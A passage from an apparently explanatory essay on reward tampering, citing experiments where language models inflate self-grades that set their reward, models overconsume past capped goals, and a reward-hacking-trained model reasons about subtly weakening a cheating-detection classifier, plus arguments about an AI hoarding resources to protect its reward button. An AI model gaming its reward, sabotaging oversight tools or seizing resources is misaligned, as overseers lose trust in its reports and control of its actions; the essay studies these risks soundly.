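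When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to nearly 1 while measured quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Across the summarising runs, the models' grades were about 0.92 higher than measured quality when the grade set the reward, and about 0.55 higher when it had no effect. Both conditions used the same grading prompt, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation and ordinary overconfidence for the rest. Self-grades for film reviews were inflated by only about 0.20. Mistral also gave itself high grades in arithmetic, but still got about 75% of the answers right.

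The models acted as the proof predicts, but they need not have calculated anything. The training method compares each reward with a running average and makes the model's behavior more likely when the reward is above that average. If a model gives itself a higher grade, training makes high grades more likely, whether or not the model understands that the grade is its reward. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation better might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy it.

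### Goals with a right amount

Homeostasis is the process by which living bodies keep quantities such as temperature near a set point. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested this idea in a small grid world with food. In one version, more food always scores higher. In another, the agent loses points for eating too little or too much. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard learning methods, each with three network designs, for about a million steps. He also tested the language model GPT-4o mini, which learned only from the record of its earlier moves. The table gives average scores when the layout changes between training and testing.

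| Agent | More food is always better | There is a right amount of food |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | −92.33 to −92.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |

The best learners matched the hand-written rules when more was better, but no learner did noticeably better than random moves when there was a right amount to eat. With a fixed layout, learners did only a little better, and the best scored −72.91. The scores combine the penalties for eating too little and too much, so they don't show which mistake the agents made. GPT-4o mini also had only one trial per task.

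*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep to a bounded goal at all by giving GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku a task made only of numbers. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume to keep a randomly drifting level near a target. It earned 1 point per unit consumed, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of that distance. Each model had ten runs. With one level to control, both models mostly succeeded.

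When controlling two separate levels, both models sometimes raised one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels properly for about 40 steps, then kept raising one until it ended 227 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 units at a time until it was consuming 325 in a single step and the level was about 11,000 above the target. That step earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 points in penalties. The model received a separate score for each part of the task, including the penalties.

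This resembles the unlimited acquisition that Bostrom feared, but his argument does not explain it, because each extra unit here made the model's score much worse. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or falling back on a general habit of maximising, but they did not test either explanation. They publish examples rather than failure rates, and some runs went well throughout. Both models are also small and date from 2024. Still, the results show that a trained system can pursue a capped goal without limit, for reasons unrelated to lingering doubt about whether it has reached the cap.

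### Does reward become the goal?

All of these experiments train systems on reward, but that doesn't show that the systems want it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the AI was computing at the time, which concerned rubbish and bins. Later the AI may work out that it could press the button itself. But it would leave the button alone, because it would foresee that pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and that a version of itself devoted to the button would put away less rubbish. Similarly, people know that heroin produces intense pleasure, but most don't want to try it because addiction would wreck the things they care about.

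If Turner is right about a particular AI, the calculation for an AI already at maximum reward doesn't apply to it. It would still want rubbish in bins, and that goal might have no upper limit.

The argument depends on how training goes. An AI that presses the button by accident early in training gets a reward and may learn to press it. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee how pressing it would affect the AI. Training might also teach the AI to value looking as if it had done the task rather than doing it, just as a student punished for cheating may learn only that getting caught is bad.

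A developer could also deliberately make an AI want the button pressed, as the post *Reward button alignment* proposes. The developer shows the AI a video of the button being pressed, rewards it immediately, and later promises presses in return for work. This is compatible with Turner's argument that an AI trained on reward need not come to want it. Strictly, such an AI would want the press rather than the reward itself, just as a hungry person wants food rather than a signal in the brain. Once it controlled the button, though, it would face much the same choice between staying put and gathering resources to protect the button.

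The learning method also matters. Turner's argument fits methods like PPO best, since they adjust behaviour directly. An AI that instead learns a model of the world and rates imagined futures by their predicted reward could give a high rating to a future in which it holds the button down, even if it had never touched the button. The agent in Cohen's argument works like this.

There is little evidence about current models. One example discussed in 2026 is a language model that researchers had trained to exploit flawed rewards, partly in environments used to train a commercial model. When they asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such cheating, it reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly, even though nobody would apply the classifier to its current episode. It may therefore have cared about reward in other episodes. But the researchers had trained it to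 cheat, and a single transcript can't show whether it wanted reward or had learned a habit of siding with cheats.

How far ahead a reward-seeker looks is equally uncertain. A tentative 2026 estimate for near-future models that do seek reward gives a 55% chance that such a model would want reward only in its current episode, and a 45% chance that it would want reward across episodes. Training in which several copies work on the same project should favour the narrower goal, because a copy that gives up some of its own reward to help the others gets a lower score. Only a model that wanted reward across episodes would have a long future to protect once it reached the maximum reward.

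### Whether wireheading destroys competence

Some people expect that an AI whose reward is at its maximum would be unable to calculate anything. In one version of this view, the AI finds an unexpected way to reach the maximum and damages itself so badly in the process that only a small loop that delivers reward still works.

Ordinary learning also gives a reason to expect a decline. If the reward is always 1, it never differs from the recent average, so a method that learns from that difference stops correcting the system. Llama's summaries stayed poor after its grades had reached the maximum, since better summaries could not have raised them. The system also has little chance to learn to protect its reward. A permanent loss happens only once, so the system cannot practise avoiding it, although it might learn something from temporary interruptions.

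Cohen's argument requires an agent that can still plan how to protect its camera after tampering with it. An agent can do this if it learns how the world works by predicting its observations. These keep changing after its reward stops changing, so it can keep improving its predictions and plan to prevent a loss that has never happened. Mistral's arithmetic also suggests that inflating a reward doesn't necessarily destroy a skill, although arithmetic is very different from defending a power supply.

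No experiment has yet tested a capable planner that holds its own maximal reward, could lose it, and could gather resources to make it safer. Metoyer's agents could reset their needs at any time, and the language models could always award themselves a high grade, so neither had anything to protect. Pihlakas's agents could gather more food or consume more units, but they could not directly change their own scores. Metoyer's agents also failed to learn a plan that typically needed about 17 steps and would have doubled their reward, so their behavior cannot show whether a system able to plan centuries ahead would fight for more resources.
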